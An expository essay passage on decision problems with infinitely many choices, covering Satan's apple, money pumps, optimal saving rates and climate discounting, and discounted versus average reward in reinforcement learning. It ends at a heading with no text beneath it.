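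Arntzenius and colleagues devised Satan's apple for an agent who does take her later choices into account. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, and Eve may take any she likes. If she takes infinitely many, she must leave the Garden of Eden. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) values the pieces at ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, and leaving the Garden at −10 utils.

Satan tells her to consider one piece at a time. If she takes only finitely many others, she can take this piece too without having to leave. If she takes infinitely many others, she has to leave whether or not she takes this one. Either way, taking it gives her more apple, so she does better to take each piece. But taking them all leaves her with 1 − 10 = −9 utils, and she could have had 0 by taking none.

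If Eve chooses all her pieces at once, she can reject this argument. Similar reasoning does work for finite choices. Suppose you are choosing an outfit from a finite wardrobe, and your green pants look better than any other pair with everything else you own. One of your outfits must be the best, and it must include the green pants, since you could improve any other outfit by changing into them. Eve has infinitely many combinations and no best one, so she could always improve a combination by adding a piece, but that doesn't mean she should take every piece.

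When Satan offers the pieces one after another, Eve does well if she can bind herself irrevocably to a course of action, such as taking the first million pieces and no more. Without this power, she has to consider how each choice will affect later ones. If taking the first piece would lead her to take all the rest, and refusing it would lead her to refuse them all, she should refuse. But the effect must be completely reliable. If refusing left her with an independent chance of one in ten million of taking each later piece, she would still be certain to take infinitely many.

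Suppose she is sure that her present choice has no effect on later ones. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that she is then rationally required to take every piece and lose the Garden. They compare her to an infinite group of advisers in separate rooms, each deciding about one piece on her behalf. No adviser can influence the others, so each should recommend taking his piece.

They also reject the idea that each choice could be rational while the series is irrational, because people only make particular decisions at particular times. In their view, "certain situations exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". *Deciding and time* (2014) extends their analysis to the Devil's offer, including a version in which the player doesn't know she faces infinitely many choices.

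### Is the lack of this power an excuse?

Meacham calls the idea behind this defense the Binding Principle: if a decision theory gives bad results only for agents who can't bind themselves, those results don't count against it. He thinks we should reject it. If Eve could bind herself, she would have extra options and so face a different problem. Her doing well in that problem wouldn't excuse the theory's bad advice in the original one.

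He compares this to the case of a man who must go to either Damascus or Aleppo, knowing that Death has almost certainly predicted his choice and will be waiting in that city. Tossing a coin whose result Death couldn't predict would give him an even chance of survival. But he has no such coin, so a theory can't excuse its advice by pointing out that one would help him.

Meacham describes a decision theory that doesn't lead Eve to disaster, which weakens the case for the principle. In *cohesive decision theory*, an agent evaluates complete strategies from her initial point of view and then acts on the best one, even if she never committed herself to it. When no strategy is best, she may use one that is good enough. Eve could therefore take 100 pieces and refuse the next, though the theory doesn't require her to stop. Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen proposed rules that do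 require her to stop if she planned to.

Arntzenius and colleagues have already considered a plan that Eve is free to abandon. When Satan offers her the million-and-first piece, taking it has higher expected utility than refusing, so they think her plan gives her no reason to refuse. Meacham replies that this kind of objection relies on the standard theory's account of what is reasonable. He seems right that the disaster counts against the standard theory, since other rules avoid it. The drawback of those rules is that Eve must be willing to refuse a piece that would do her no harm.

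The Binding Principle would also affect the debate over Newcomb's problem. You can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if she expected you to take both. Causal decision theory evaluates a choice only by what it brings about, and recommends taking both boxes. Evidential decision theory also treats your choice as evidence about the prediction, and recommends taking only the closed box. Followers of evidential decision theory usually end up richer, and they cite this as an argument for it.

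Causal theorists reply that evidential theorists do badly too if both boxes are transparent, because they then take both and usually find the first empty. But evidential theorists who could bind themselves beforehand would commit to taking one box, so the Binding Principle would excuse this failure. The principle wouldn't excuse causal theorists if the predictor made her prediction before they were born, because no commitment of theirs could affect the prediction. This is awkward for Arntzenius and colleagues, who are causal decision theorists.

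### Money pumps

Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each of three trades and end up with what they started with. Philosophers call this series of trades a money pump and often use it to argue that circular preferences are irrational.

Eve's preferences aren't circular, but a trader can do the same to her. Suppose she starts with a contract for no pieces of apple. The trader offers her one piece, then two, then three, and so on, charging half the value of each new piece. If the trades get faster and faster, they can all take place within two minutes. She then has a contract for every piece, worth −9 utils, and has paid half a util for it. She would pay up to 9 utils to return to the contract for no pieces, after which the trader could start again.

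Bartha and colleagues find this troubling because Eve's preferences have no obvious defect. They consider several solutions, including binding and deliberative dynamics. Deliberative dynamics treats a decision as a process of repeatedly revising one's inclinations. They conclude that if these solutions fail, money pump arguments are invalid.

Arntzenius and colleagues draw a narrower conclusion about *Dutch books*, sets of bets like McGee's that an agent finds acceptable one by one but that together guarantee a loss. They argue that Dutch books show nothing about an agent's rationality when there are infinitely many bets, because an agent can consistently approve of each bet and reject the whole set. A defender of money pump arguments could also distinguish finite from infinite cases. The usual argument against circular preferences needs only three trades, but the trader needs infinitely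 many to exploit Eve.

### Settling for nearly the best

An agent with no best plan could choose a plan whose value is within a small distance of the upper limit. This works for Eve, who can never get a full util of apple without losing the Garden. The first ten pieces give her 0.999 utils, and an eleventh would add less than 0.0005. Ms. C can do something similar by playing on day 199, which brings her flow rate within 0.01 of its limit.

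Eve must also stop as soon as she is close enough to the limit. If she only requires her current plan to be within 0.001 utils of it, she can plan to stop after an eleventh piece, take it, then plan to stop after a twelfth, and so on, always having an acceptable plan but never carrying it out.

The method fails in Trumped because the totals have no upper limit, so a million deals bring Donald no closer to a best total than one deal does. For such cases, Meacham would let an agent choose any act worth at least 10ⁿ utils for some large n, but nothing in Donald's situation determines n. He would spend 1,000 days in Hell first if he aimed for 1,000 utils, and more than 2,700 years if he aimed for a million.

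The size of a util is arbitrary too. If we counted a day in Heaven as 10 utils and a day in Hell as −10, Donald's preferences would be the same, but he would reach 1,000 utils after 100 deals. Eve can avoid this problem by measuring her shortfall as a share of the difference between her best and worst possible results, but Donald can't because that difference is infinite for him.

Arntzenius and colleagues agree that "pick a large number" is useful advice only when utility has an upper limit. Without one, they would rank the choices instead of asking which is rational, so that ten deals are better than nine and eleven are better than ten. They admit that this doesn't explain what would make someone settle on a particular number. They compare the problem to Buridan's ass, a donkey that will go to one of two equally attractive bales of hay rather than starve. But the donkey loses nothing by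 choosing either bale, whereas Donald, whatever number he chose, could have done better by accepting one more deal.

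## Saving, investing and the postponed spending of wealth

Someone who saves a dollar at 4% interest gives up a dollar of spending now and can spend four cents more in every later year. Like a go lesson, this exchanges a one-off cost for a permanent gain, and there is always another dollar to save. But unlike an extra util for the player, an extra dollar matters less to people who are already rich. How much less it matters determines whether there is a best amount to save.

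### How much to save at a constant return

Suppose a family that never dies out lives on wealth that earns a return r every year. It saves a share s of its income and consumes the rest, so its wealth, income and consumption all grow at the rate s × r. If r is 4% and the family saves half its income, all three grow by 2% a year.

The best share depends on two more numbers. Economists write ρ for the yearly rate of pure time preference, which is unrelated to the flow rate that shares its symbol, and η for how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. When consumption doubles, an extra dollar adds 1/2^η as much utility as before, which is half as much if η is 1 and a quarter as much if η is 2.

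At the best savings rate, the family can't gain by moving a dollar of spending from one year to the next. A dollar that waits a year earns r. But its weight falls by ρ, and its usefulness falls by η × s × r because the family is richer by then. These effects balance when

r = ρ + η × s × r, so s = (r − ρ)/(ηr).

With a return of 4%, the formula gives these savings rates.

| Pure time preference | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
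|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 97.5% | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| 1% | 75% | 50% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 3% | 25% | 17% | 12.5% | 8% |

Without time preference, the formula reduces to 1/η, which does not depend on the return. For η = 2, Ramsey's method of adding up shortfalls from a fixed level confirms this. Utility is −1/c, where c is consumption, so it can approach zero but never reach it. The total shortfall from zero is proportional to 1/(s(1 − s)), which is smallest when s is one half. The family needs no discounting because, as it keeps getting richer, the permanent gain from an extra dollar saved adds less utility each year, and the total utility added is finite.

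If η is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption and has no upper limit. A family that saves 95% of its income starts with half the consumption of one that saves 90%, but its consumption grows by 3.8% a year instead of 3.6%. The family that saves more catches up in consumption after about 350 years and in total utility after about 700. Any higher savings rate below 100% also eventually overtakes any lower one, but a family that saves everything never consumes anything. This is the same problem the go player had with lessons.

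### The 97.5% savings rate

Nicholas Stern's 2006 review of climate change for the British government recommended strong, immediate action costing about 1% of world output a year. It set ρ at 0.1% and η at 1. Dasgupta (2006), in *Accounting for well-being*, pointed out that with a 4% return these values imply saving 97.5% of national income. He called this "patently absurd", given that Britain was saving about 15%.

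Dasgupta accepted the low rate of time preference but objected to η = 1, which would have people make huge sacrifices for later generations who will be much richer. He added that a higher η need not weaken the case for climate policy. It reduces the value of benefits to descendants if they are rich, but it also gives more weight to the possibility that climate change will leave them poor.

Time preference still made a large difference to the policy. The economist William Nordhaus, a critic of the review, also set η at 1, but started ρ at 3% and let it fall to about 1% over 300 years. According to Dasgupta, Nordhaus's model estimated the damage from a ton of carbon at about $13, while the review's main estimate was about $310. With ρ at 0.1%, the same model gave about $150.

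Brad DeLong defended the review by adding technical progress to Dasgupta's calculation. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he called consuming 77.5% of output "far from absurd". But he agreed with Dasgupta that the choice of η was the main issue and thought the review should have tried values from 1 to 5.

Smith (2009), in *Stern, Climate Policy and Saving Rates*, attributes the extreme figure to a different assumption. The formula treats the return as constant however much capital a country accumulates, as if doubling the machines always doubled output, even with the same number of workers. In the standard growth model, each further machine adds less than the one before, and the best savings rate settles at

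s = α × (x + n + δ)/(δ + ρ + ηx),

where α is the share of output that goes to the owners of capital, x is the growth rate from technical progress, n is population growth and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. The discounted total is finite only if the denominator is larger than the sum in brackets, so s is always below α, which is typically about 30%. With 2% technical progress, 5% wear and a constant population, the review's values give a rate of 29.6%, or 23.1% if η is 2.

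Smith also calculated savings rates in DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and the economy. They never exceeded 32% with the review's values, or 26% with η = 2, which Stern later said he would have chosen with hindsight. These results are a good answer to the claim that Stern's values would impoverish people in a realistic economy. They would not have satisfied Kenneth Arrow, who, as Smith notes, wanted a rate of time preference that gives acceptable savings under any physically possible technology.

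### The golden rule

When returns diminish, there is a limit to the consumption that saving can provide. Suppose that the number of workers grows by 2% a year, that capital never wears out, and that a worker with k units of capital produces 0.4√k units a year. To equip the new workers equally well, the economy must invest 0.02k units per worker each year. It can therefore sustain consumption per worker of

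0.4√k − 0.02k.

Sustained consumption per worker is highest when capital per worker, k, is 100. Each worker then produces 4 units, of which 2 go into new capital and 2 into consumption. A larger stock would raise output further, but the extra capital needed to equip new workers to the same standard would exceed the extra output. This stock is the economy's *golden rule*. Shiell (2005), in *Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model*, defines it for this kind of economy as the stock at which one more unit of capital adds output at the rate of population growth.

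A planner who maximizes the flow rate of consumption aims for the golden rule. All paths that end up there therefore tie, however much the first generations give up to build the 100 units. Koopmans's method breaks these ties by adding up the shortfalls in utility along each path.

A planner who discounts stops at a smaller stock. Let f′(k) be the output that one more unit of capital adds. Adding that unit for every worker, and equipping new workers to match, costs 1 unit of consumption now and brings f′(k) − 0.02 units a year forever. By the purchase rule, the planner should do this only while

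(f′(k) − 0.02)/ρ > 1,

and should therefore stop when f′(k) has fallen to 0.02 + ρ.

| Pure time preference | Capital per worker | Sustained consumption per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (golden rule) | 100 | 2.00 |
| 0.1% | 91 | 1.995 |
| 1% | 44 | 1.78 |
| 2% | 25 | 1.50 |
| 3% | 16 | 1.28 |

Economists call these smaller stocks modified golden rules. At a discount rate of 3%, people give up more than a third of the consumption they could have sustained forever, because building up the extra capital would require cutting current consumption too much.

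No planner should keep capital above the golden-rule level. With 144 units of capital per worker, the economy can sustain only 1.92 units of consumption per worker a year. Each worker could instead consume 44 units immediately and 2 units a year from then on, which is better at every date. Ray (2010), in *The Phelps–Koopmans theorem and potential optimality*, explains that this result holds whenever returns to capital diminish steadily, but can fail if returns rise over some range. Ray constructs an economy in which a discounting planner with unusual preferences alternates forever between high and low consumption, with capital always above the golden-rule level.

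A planner who discounts the future can also end up at the golden rule. Camacho, Ruan and Zou (2025), in *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction*, study an economy where capital earns a constant return up to a fixed maximum. If the planner's discount rate is below that return, the best plan is to build capital up to the maximum in a finite time and then consume all the net output forever. For example, with a 4% return, a 3% discount rate and η = ½, an economy that starts with half the maximum reaches it in about 61 years. Similarly, when the professional has only a limited number of lessons to offer, the go player takes them all if he is patient enough.

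### The indefinitely postponed splurge

Koopmans avoided discounting only by comparing welfare per head, which gives each person in a later, larger generation less weight. If the population grows by 2% a year, a planner who weights every person equally has to give welfare per head 2% more weight each year, which amounts to a discount rate of −2%. Koopmans found that zero is the lowest rate for which a best path exists.

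Suppose the economy is at the golden rule and each worker saves an extra 0.01 units this year. The additional capital produces just enough to give each new worker the same extra amount of capital. People can therefore consume an extra 0.01 units each in any one later year. If they do so after 35 years, twice as many people benefit as made the sacrifice. After 350 years, about a thousand times as many do. Waiting longer is always better, but if everyone waits, nobody benefits. Koopmans called this the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge".

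Shiell proves that no best path exists by first giving the planner an end date. The best plan is then to build up capital and consume all of it before that date. A later end date means lower consumption at the start, because more people can share in the consumption at the end. As the end date gets later without limit, consumption on any given date falls to zero. In the example, capital approaches 400 units per worker, where equipping new workers uses all output.

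In Shiell's solution, the planner rules out every path on which consumption ever falls. This excludes splurges, in which people consume more than the economy can sustain and must later consume less, so nobody saves for one. A best path then exists, even with equal weight for every person. On that path, consumption rises to the golden rule level and stays there. Shiell describes this as a contract between generations, in which early generations save and later ones agree not to take more than the golden rule provides.

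Shiell also builds the contract into the planner's objective, by counting utility above the golden rule level as a loss as large as that from an equal shortfall below it. The contract prevents endless saving, but it has the unattractive consequence of also ruling out harmless consumption. If people inherit 144 units of capital per worker, they could consume the extra 44 units without harming anyone. Shiell's planner instead keeps their consumption at 2 units a year while the surplus gradually goes into equipping new workers.

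### Could a society save forever?

In *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, Rendall (2018) argues that no society could get trapped in endless saving, whether each generation succeeded in following undiscounted utilitarianism or only tried to. Rendall supports this in *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness* by arguing that if it is right for us to invest almost everything, it is also right for every later generation in the same position. Since this would keep everyone poor forever, no plausible moral theory could require it.

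The argument against endless saving is convincing. By utilitarian standards, endless saving is the worst thing a society could do, just as endless lessons are the worst schedule for the go player. A generation that expects all its successors to keep saving also has no reason to save, because nobody would ever enjoy the proceeds. But the argument doesn't determine when to stop saving. Rendall accepts that people can't use undiscounted utilitarianism to work out how much to save unless they can foresee the end of the world. Rendall considers discounting a defensible response, provided that people also follow a rule against risking catastrophe.

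Rendall also doubts that ordinary investments keep paying off for centuries, and asks whether we would be much better off if the ancient Greeks or Romans had invested more. Compound interest supports this doubt, because a dollar earning 4% a year for 2,000 years would grow to about 10³⁴ dollars, far more than all the wealth on Earth. No real investment earns a constant return for that long, so the gain from extra saving probably fades, just as the go player's strokes and breakthroughs gradually erased the benefit of his lessons.

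### A wrinkle in the climate

Nordhaus imagined that scientists discover a "wrinkle" in the climate that will permanently reduce consumption by a small amount from 2200 on, unless people pay to prevent it now. In the published figures, quoted by Rendall (2019) in *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, the Stern Review's assumptions would justify cutting consumption per person from $10,000 to $4,400 for one year today to prevent a fall from $130,000 to $129,870 two centuries from now and ever after. In an earlier draft by Nordhaus, which the Cato Institute quotes, the loss was 0.01% instead of 0.1%, and the payment was 15% of world consumption, or about $7 trillion.

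The published figure is easy to reproduce. With η = 1, losing 0.1% of consumption reduces utility by about 0.001 utils a year at any level of income. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the total loss, valued at the time it begins, is 0.001/0.001 = 1 util, and 200 years of discounting reduce this to 0.82 utils. People today lose 0.82 utils when their consumption falls to e^(−0.82), or 44%, of its former level.

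Different values of ρ and η give very different answers. The table assumes that consumption keeps growing by 1.3% a year, the review's base rate.

| Pure time preference | Largest justified sacrifice, η = 1 | Largest justified sacrifice, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any amount below $10,000 | $59 |
| 0.1% | $5,590 | $45 |
| 1% | $134 | $4.50 |
| 3% | $0.83 | $0.04 |

With η = 2, the sacrifice is small even without time preference. The money loss is permanent and grows with income, but the people who bear it get richer and mind it less every year. The example is therefore a stronger objection to combining a low ρ with η = 1 than to a low ρ alone, which is consistent with Dasgupta's diagnosis.

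Rendall replies that neither discounting nor a higher η solves the problem, because a larger future population brings it back. Suppose that before 2200 people shrink to five inches tall, so the Earth can support far more of them. At the 4% discount rate that Nordhaus prefers for consumption, $130 in two hundred years is worth about 5 cents today. If there were more than 108,000 times as many people as now, preventing even a single year's loss would justify the sacrifice. With η = 2 and a time preference of 0.1%, preventing the permanent loss would justify it if there were about 280 times as many people as now.

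Rendall thinks people may refuse for a different reason. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler holds that people have an "agent-centered prerogative" to give their own interests extra weight. Arrow had used this idea to defend time preference, because without time preference, any investment "short of the entire income" would be worse than a larger one. In Rendall's narrower version, people today may refuse to impoverish themselves for any number of others who will be much better off anyway, but they may not ignore harm to people who will be poor. Even if there is only a 1% chance that climate change impoverishes later generations, the expected number of victims is enormous, and averaging them with rich people in other possible futures hides that harm.

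This is a reasonable account of what one generation owes another, and it explains why the size of the future population doesn't settle the question. But it doesn't help the go player. He would benefit from his own sacrifice, so he has no one else's claims to weigh against his own.

### The trust that never pays out

Landesman also posed a problem about a charitable trust whose money will go to fight famine and poverty when someone ends the trust. The money grows somewhat faster than famine and poverty do. If, for example, it grows by 5% a year and the cost of helping one person grows by 3%, each year of waiting lets the trust help about 2% more people. Ending the trust next year is therefore always better than ending it now, but if the trustees always wait, they help no one. Donors deciding whether to give now or later call this the philanthropist's paradox.

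The paradox has an answer if the opportunity to help will end on a known date, or if the trust will eventually have enough money to solve every problem it addresses. The donor could also bind the trustees to a particular date, but some later date would always be better.

A further difficulty is that a donor who cares only about people alive at the time of the decision may plan to give but never do so. Suppose the fund doubles every 50 years, and the share of today's people who are still alive falls steadily to zero over a century. The best plan is to give after 28 years, when the fund will be 47% larger and 72% of today's people will still be alive. But if the donor's successors share his outlook, they will count the people born since then, repeat the calculation and wait another 28 years. If this continues, the money is never given, even though each plan set a date for giving it.

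One alternative is to spend part of the fund each year and let the rest grow. Suppose a fund starts with $1 million, earns 5% a year after inflation, and pays out a fixed fraction of its value each year. The table shows how much it has given away in total.

| Fraction paid out each year | After 50 years | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 300 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2.6 million | $6.8 million | $25 million | $75 million |
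| 2% | $2.3 million | $12.1 million | $246 million | $4.7 billion |
| 1% | $1.5 million | $12.4 million | $637 million | $32 billion |
| 0.1% | $0.2 million | $2.4 million | $292 million | $35 billion |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The fund now does some good every year, and over an endless future it gives away an infinite amount. But if every dollar does the same good whenever the fund spends it, no fraction is best. Any smaller fraction above zero eventually does more good than a larger one, because the fund grows faster, while a fraction of zero does less good than any other.

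The assumption that every dollar does the same good is probably wrong, since a charity usually pays for its most valuable work first. If each extra dollar becomes a quarter as useful whenever the yearly budget doubles, η is 2, and the savings formula applies to the trust as it did to the family. Trustees with no time preference should then reinvest half the income and spend the rest, or 2.5% of the fund each year. If each extra dollar becomes half as useful when the budget doubles, η is 1, and the fraction they should spend is again zero.

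## Discounted and average reward in machine learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually changes its behavior to get more reward. If a task ends, as a game of chess does, the program can maximize its total reward. Tasks such as routing internet traffic or managing warehouse stock have no natural end, so whoever trains the program has to decide how to compare endless streams of rewards. They usually discount later rewards, but some researchers prefer to maximize average reward, their name for the flow rate.

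### Programs that cannot represent every plan

In 2019 Naik and colleagues argued that discounting does not define an objective for endless tasks of realistic size. A discounted value depends on the starting situation, and a plan that is better from one situation may be worse from another. This is not a problem if the program can choose a separate action for every situation, because Richard Bellman and Stuart Dreyfus proved in 1959 that some plan is then best from all of them. But large tasks have too many situations to list, so the program has to use a compact rule, such as a neural network, and may be unable to represent the best plan. Usually, none of the plans it can represent is best from every situation.

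For example, suppose a program plays go against a beginner and an expert in turn, forever, and can't tell them apart. It must always play fast or always play slowly. Fast play earns 3 utils against the beginner, slow play earns 4 utils against the expert, and the other two combinations earn nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5 per game, the two plans have these values.

| Plan | Value if the beginner is first | Value if the expert is first | Average of the two | Average × (1 − γ) |
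|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 4.00 | 2.00 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Always slow | 2.67 | 5.33 | 4 | 2 |

Fast play is better if the beginner comes first, and slow play if the expert does. To give each plan a single score, someone has to weight the starting situations. Naik and colleagues propose weighting each situation by how often the program meets it when following the plan. Here the program meets each opponent half the time, so the scores are 3 and 4. Multiplying them by 1 − γ gives the flow rates of the two plans, 1.5 and 2 utils a game.

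The same holds in general. Suppose we draw the starting situation at random, using the long-run frequencies under some plan. Every later situation then has the same frequencies, so the expected payoff in each period is the flow rate ρ, and the discounted total is ρ/(1 − γ). Discounting multiplies every plan's flow rate by the same number, so it doesn't affect which plan is best.

A program trained with discounting does not necessarily maximize its average reward. Common algorithms such as Q-learning estimate the discounted value of each action and choose the action with the highest value in the present situation, rather than maximizing the average of those values over all the situations they meet. As in the earlier example of the two loops, a program of this kind that discounts heavily will take a small reward now over a larger one later.

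### Does this matter to the go player?

The argument is weaker as a claim about what an agent should want. The go player is in one situation today, and the discounted value from that situation gives every plan a score, even if he can't carry out all of them. Naik and colleagues considered scoring plans this way from the program's starting situation, but rejected it because it gives too much weight to the early part of a long life and because the program may never return to where it started. That is a good reason for a designer who cares equally about early and late performance, but it won't persuade someone who cares less about later utility, since it assumes that he shouldn't.

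Weighting situations by long-run frequency also removes every one-off cost. If the player takes a lesson, he spends only a limited time as a beginner who has had none, so that situation has a long-run frequency of zero. He pays for the lesson in that situation, so its price drops out of the score, as it does from any flow rate.

The example does show a difficulty for agents who discount. Before a game with the beginner, the program's designer would choose to play fast forever, but one game later would choose to play slowly forever. Strotz's result that a constant discount rate prevents such changes of mind assumes that the agent can choose a different action in every situation. An agent with a more limited choice of plans can still change its mind. The argument is mainly about training, though, and in their later work on reward centering Naik and colleagues treat the discount factor as a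 setting of the algorithm and judge the results by average reward.

### Reward centering

Discounted values are hard to learn when γ is close to 1, because they contain the large term ρ/(1 − γ), which is the same in every situation and doesn't help the program choose between actions. Reward centering removes most of this term by subtracting a running estimate r̄ of the average reward from each reward. The program also keeps an estimate V of the value of each situation. Each time it moves from situation s to s′ and receives a reward r, it takes three steps.

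1. It calculates its error, δ = r − r̄ + γV(s′) − V(s).
2. It changes V(s) by αδ, where α is a small number that sets the speed of learning.
3. It changes r̄ by β(r − r̄), where β is another small number.

The agent in the earlier example moves from A to B to C and back to A, earning 3 utils on the first move and nothing on the others. Suppose α and β are 0.1, γ is 0.99, and all the estimates start at 0. On the first move the error is 3, so V(A) and r̄ both rise to 0.3. On the second move the reward is 0, which is 0.3 below the estimated average, so V(B) falls to −0.03 and r̄ falls to 0.27. In time r̄ settles around 1, the true average, and the values of A, B and C need to reach only about 1, −1 and 0.

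Without centering, the program would have to learn values of about 101, 99 and 100. It starts from 0 and closes about a thousandth of the gap on each trip around the loop, so it takes nearly 7,000 moves to get within 10%. With γ at 0.999, the values are ten times as large and take about ten times as long to learn. During learning, small errors in these large values can hide the differences between situations, which are all that matter for choosing well.

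The third step works only if the program is evaluating the plan it is following. A program often tries other actions to learn, and r̄ then approaches the average reward of its actual behavior rather than that of the plan being evaluated. If r̄ is wrong by k, every value is wrong by k/(1 − γ), so an error of 0.25 shifts all the values by 25 when γ is 0.99. Naik and colleagues therefore propose a second version, which changes r̄ by a small multiple of δ instead. This version uses the values as well as the rewards, and it estimates the evaluated plan's average reward well.

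They tested this version with Q-learning on a task in which the program accepts or rejects jobs for a group of servers and earns 1, 2, 4 or 8 points for each job it accepts. As γ rose from 0.5 to 0.999, the typical size of the learned values grew from about 5 to 1,434 without centering, but only from 0.17 to 0.51 with it. With centering, performance kept improving up to γ = 1 over a wide range of settings, whereas without it performance got worse at high discount factors.

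Subtracting a constant from every reward is harmless only because the task never ends. If every plan loses 1 util in every period, the ranking of their flow rates stays the same. But suppose a program must reach an exit and loses 1 point for every step. Its average reward is −1 per step, and subtracting this average turns every reward into 0, so a slow route to the exit scores the same as a fast one.

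### A larger test with robots and video games

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested well-known algorithms on 21 endless tasks. Fifteen involve simulated robots and six are Atari video games. In five of the robot tasks, nothing ever returns the robot to its starting position. In another five, the robot loses 10 points and starts over whenever it falls or flips. In the last five, the algorithm controls when to start over. The games start over when the player runs out of lives. Wan and colleagues ran each algorithm ten times on each task, for 3 million steps with the robots and 5 million with the games.

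Each restart in these tasks carries a penalty, and the programs learned to accept it. A humanoid robot trained with the SAC algorithm started over 164 times in 10,000 steps and averaged 8.0 points a step. When Wan and colleagues instead had SAC maximize reward only up to the first fall, the robot started over about once in 10,000 steps but averaged 6.2 points a step. Under that objective, a fall ended the stream of reward, which is much worse than losing 10 points.

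They then raised the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 in the robot tasks. Average reward fell in 53 of the 60 combinations of task and algorithm, although some of the declines were too small to be statistically significant. The table shows results for seven of the tasks, averaged over the four algorithms. The percentages refer to how far a program's average reward exceeds that of random actions.

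| Robot task | Change without centering | Change with centering |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, starts over after a flip | −9% | −2% |
| Ant, starts over after a flip | −18% | −3% |
| Hopper, starts over after a fall | −13% | 0% |
| Humanoid, starts over after a fall | −59% | −8% |
| Walker, starts over after a fall | −18% | 0% |
| Ant, never starts over | −42% | −34% |
| Humanoid standing up, never starts over | −21% | −21% |

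Wan and colleagues measured average reward, and a higher discount factor brings the programs' objective closer to it. If the programs could calculate perfectly, raising the discount factor should have improved their results or left them unchanged, so the decline must come from the difficulty of learning. Centering removed most of the decline in the first five tasks but helped much less in the last two, where the programs rarely learned to do the task well at any discount factor. Naik and colleagues had found more favorable results on smaller problems, and Wan and colleagues still recommend tuning the discount factor.

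### Purchases that cannot be undone

For the robots that never start over, Wan and colleagues chose tasks in which the program can move between any two situations that it could keep returning to. They let the ant's legs bend further so that it could right itself after flipping, and they left out the one-legged hopper, which can't get up once it has fallen. Researchers usually assume that a program can recover from its mistakes, because no algorithm that learns by trial and error can guarantee a good result if one bad trial can trap it forever.

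The assumption also simplifies average reward, because an agent that can always get back to where it was has the same best achievable flow rate from every situation, so one number such as r̄ is enough. If some choices are final, the best flow rate may depend on what the agent has already done.

The go player's original problem violates this assumption, because he can never return to the skill he had before a lesson. The version with strokes fits the assumption better, since he can lose skill and buy it back.

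*Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, October 2026) presented algorithms that do without the assumption. In a multichain problem, different choices can leave an agent permanently in different regions. The algorithms require information about which moves are possible, but not about how likely their results are or what rewards they bring. They first divide the situations into regions within which the agent can move freely, then learn the best flow rate it could achieve by staying in each region. Next, they decide for each region whether the agent should stay or leave, counting only the flow rate of the region where it will end up. Finally, they turn these decisions into a complete plan.

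If the professional offers a limited number of lessons, each level of the go player's skill is a separate region with a higher flow rate than the one before. A lesson takes him to the next region, and the calculation assigns that transition a payoff of zero, so he takes every lesson, whatever it costs.

Yu and Heidt illustrate this weakness with an example. An agent moves around a region with a flow rate of 2/3 and can leave for a place that pays 1 util every period. One route to the exit costs K utils, and a slightly longer one earns 2. Both lead to the same flow rate, but an agent that takes the shorter route needlessly loses K + 2 utils, however large K is.

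To avoid such losses, they developed another algorithm that looks for plans close to bias-optimal. It uses the first algorithm's estimate of the best flow rate from each situation and discards actions that would clearly lower that rate. It then subtracts the rate from the rewards and learns discounted values with a γ close to 1. Because of the subtraction, these values stay small and approach the best possible bias.

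This is not always enough to identify a good plan. Suppose an agent can collect a single util whenever it likes and has nothing else to gain. Collecting it now is worth 1 util, and so is waiting a day, because the agent can still collect it tomorrow. Judged one step at a time, waiting is as good as collecting, so the agent might wait forever. With a γ of 0.999, waiting is worse by only 0.001 utils, a difference that a program with noisy estimates could easily miss.

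The algorithm therefore has a second stage, which considers only the actions that look nearly best and penalizes the agent in every period for the value it has yet to collect. An agent that keeps waiting receives a penalty of 1 util per period forever, while one that collects the util receives no penalty afterwards. Minimizing the average penalty selects the plan that collects the util.

Yu and Heidt proved that the algorithm eventually finds a bias-optimal plan if γ is close enough to 1 and its tolerances are small enough. The thresholds depend on the problem. In preliminary tests on 100 random problems, the first algorithm found plans with the best flow rate from about 96% of situations but did badly on the way to the final region. The bias-seeking algorithm did slightly worse on flow rate, but its rewards along the way were close to those of an exactly bias-optimal plan.

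A learner using these methods is still not in the go player's position. The methods apply to problems with finitely many situations, so there is a limit to what can be learned. They may also need experience from many separate lives or from a simulator, because a learner that has made an irreversible choice can't go back and try the alternative.

### An agent that always postpones

An agent can also wait forever without making any estimation errors. Marcus Hutter gave an example in a 2007 chapter on universal artificial intelligence, which studies an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. The agent maximizes its total reward over a lifespan of m days. It earns nothing on workdays and 1 util per day of holiday. Working s days in a row entitles it to s² days of holiday.

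With 110 days to live, the agent does best to work for 10 days and then rest for 100. With 10,100 days, it should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. As its lifespan grows without limit, so does the time it works before its holiday. An agent that followed the limit of these plans would work every day and earn nothing, just as the go player would take lessons forever. But if the agent works for 1 day and rests for 1, works for 2 and rests for 4, works for 3 and rests for 9, and so on, the share of its days spent on holiday approaches 100%.

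A short horizon leads to the same trouble if it moves forward each day. Suppose an agent always looks ten days ahead and can collect a single reward that grows a little each day. Today it plans to collect the reward on the tenth day. Tomorrow its horizon extends one day further, so it postpones collection by a day. The same happens every day, so it never collects the reward.

### Discounting to shorten a model's reasoning

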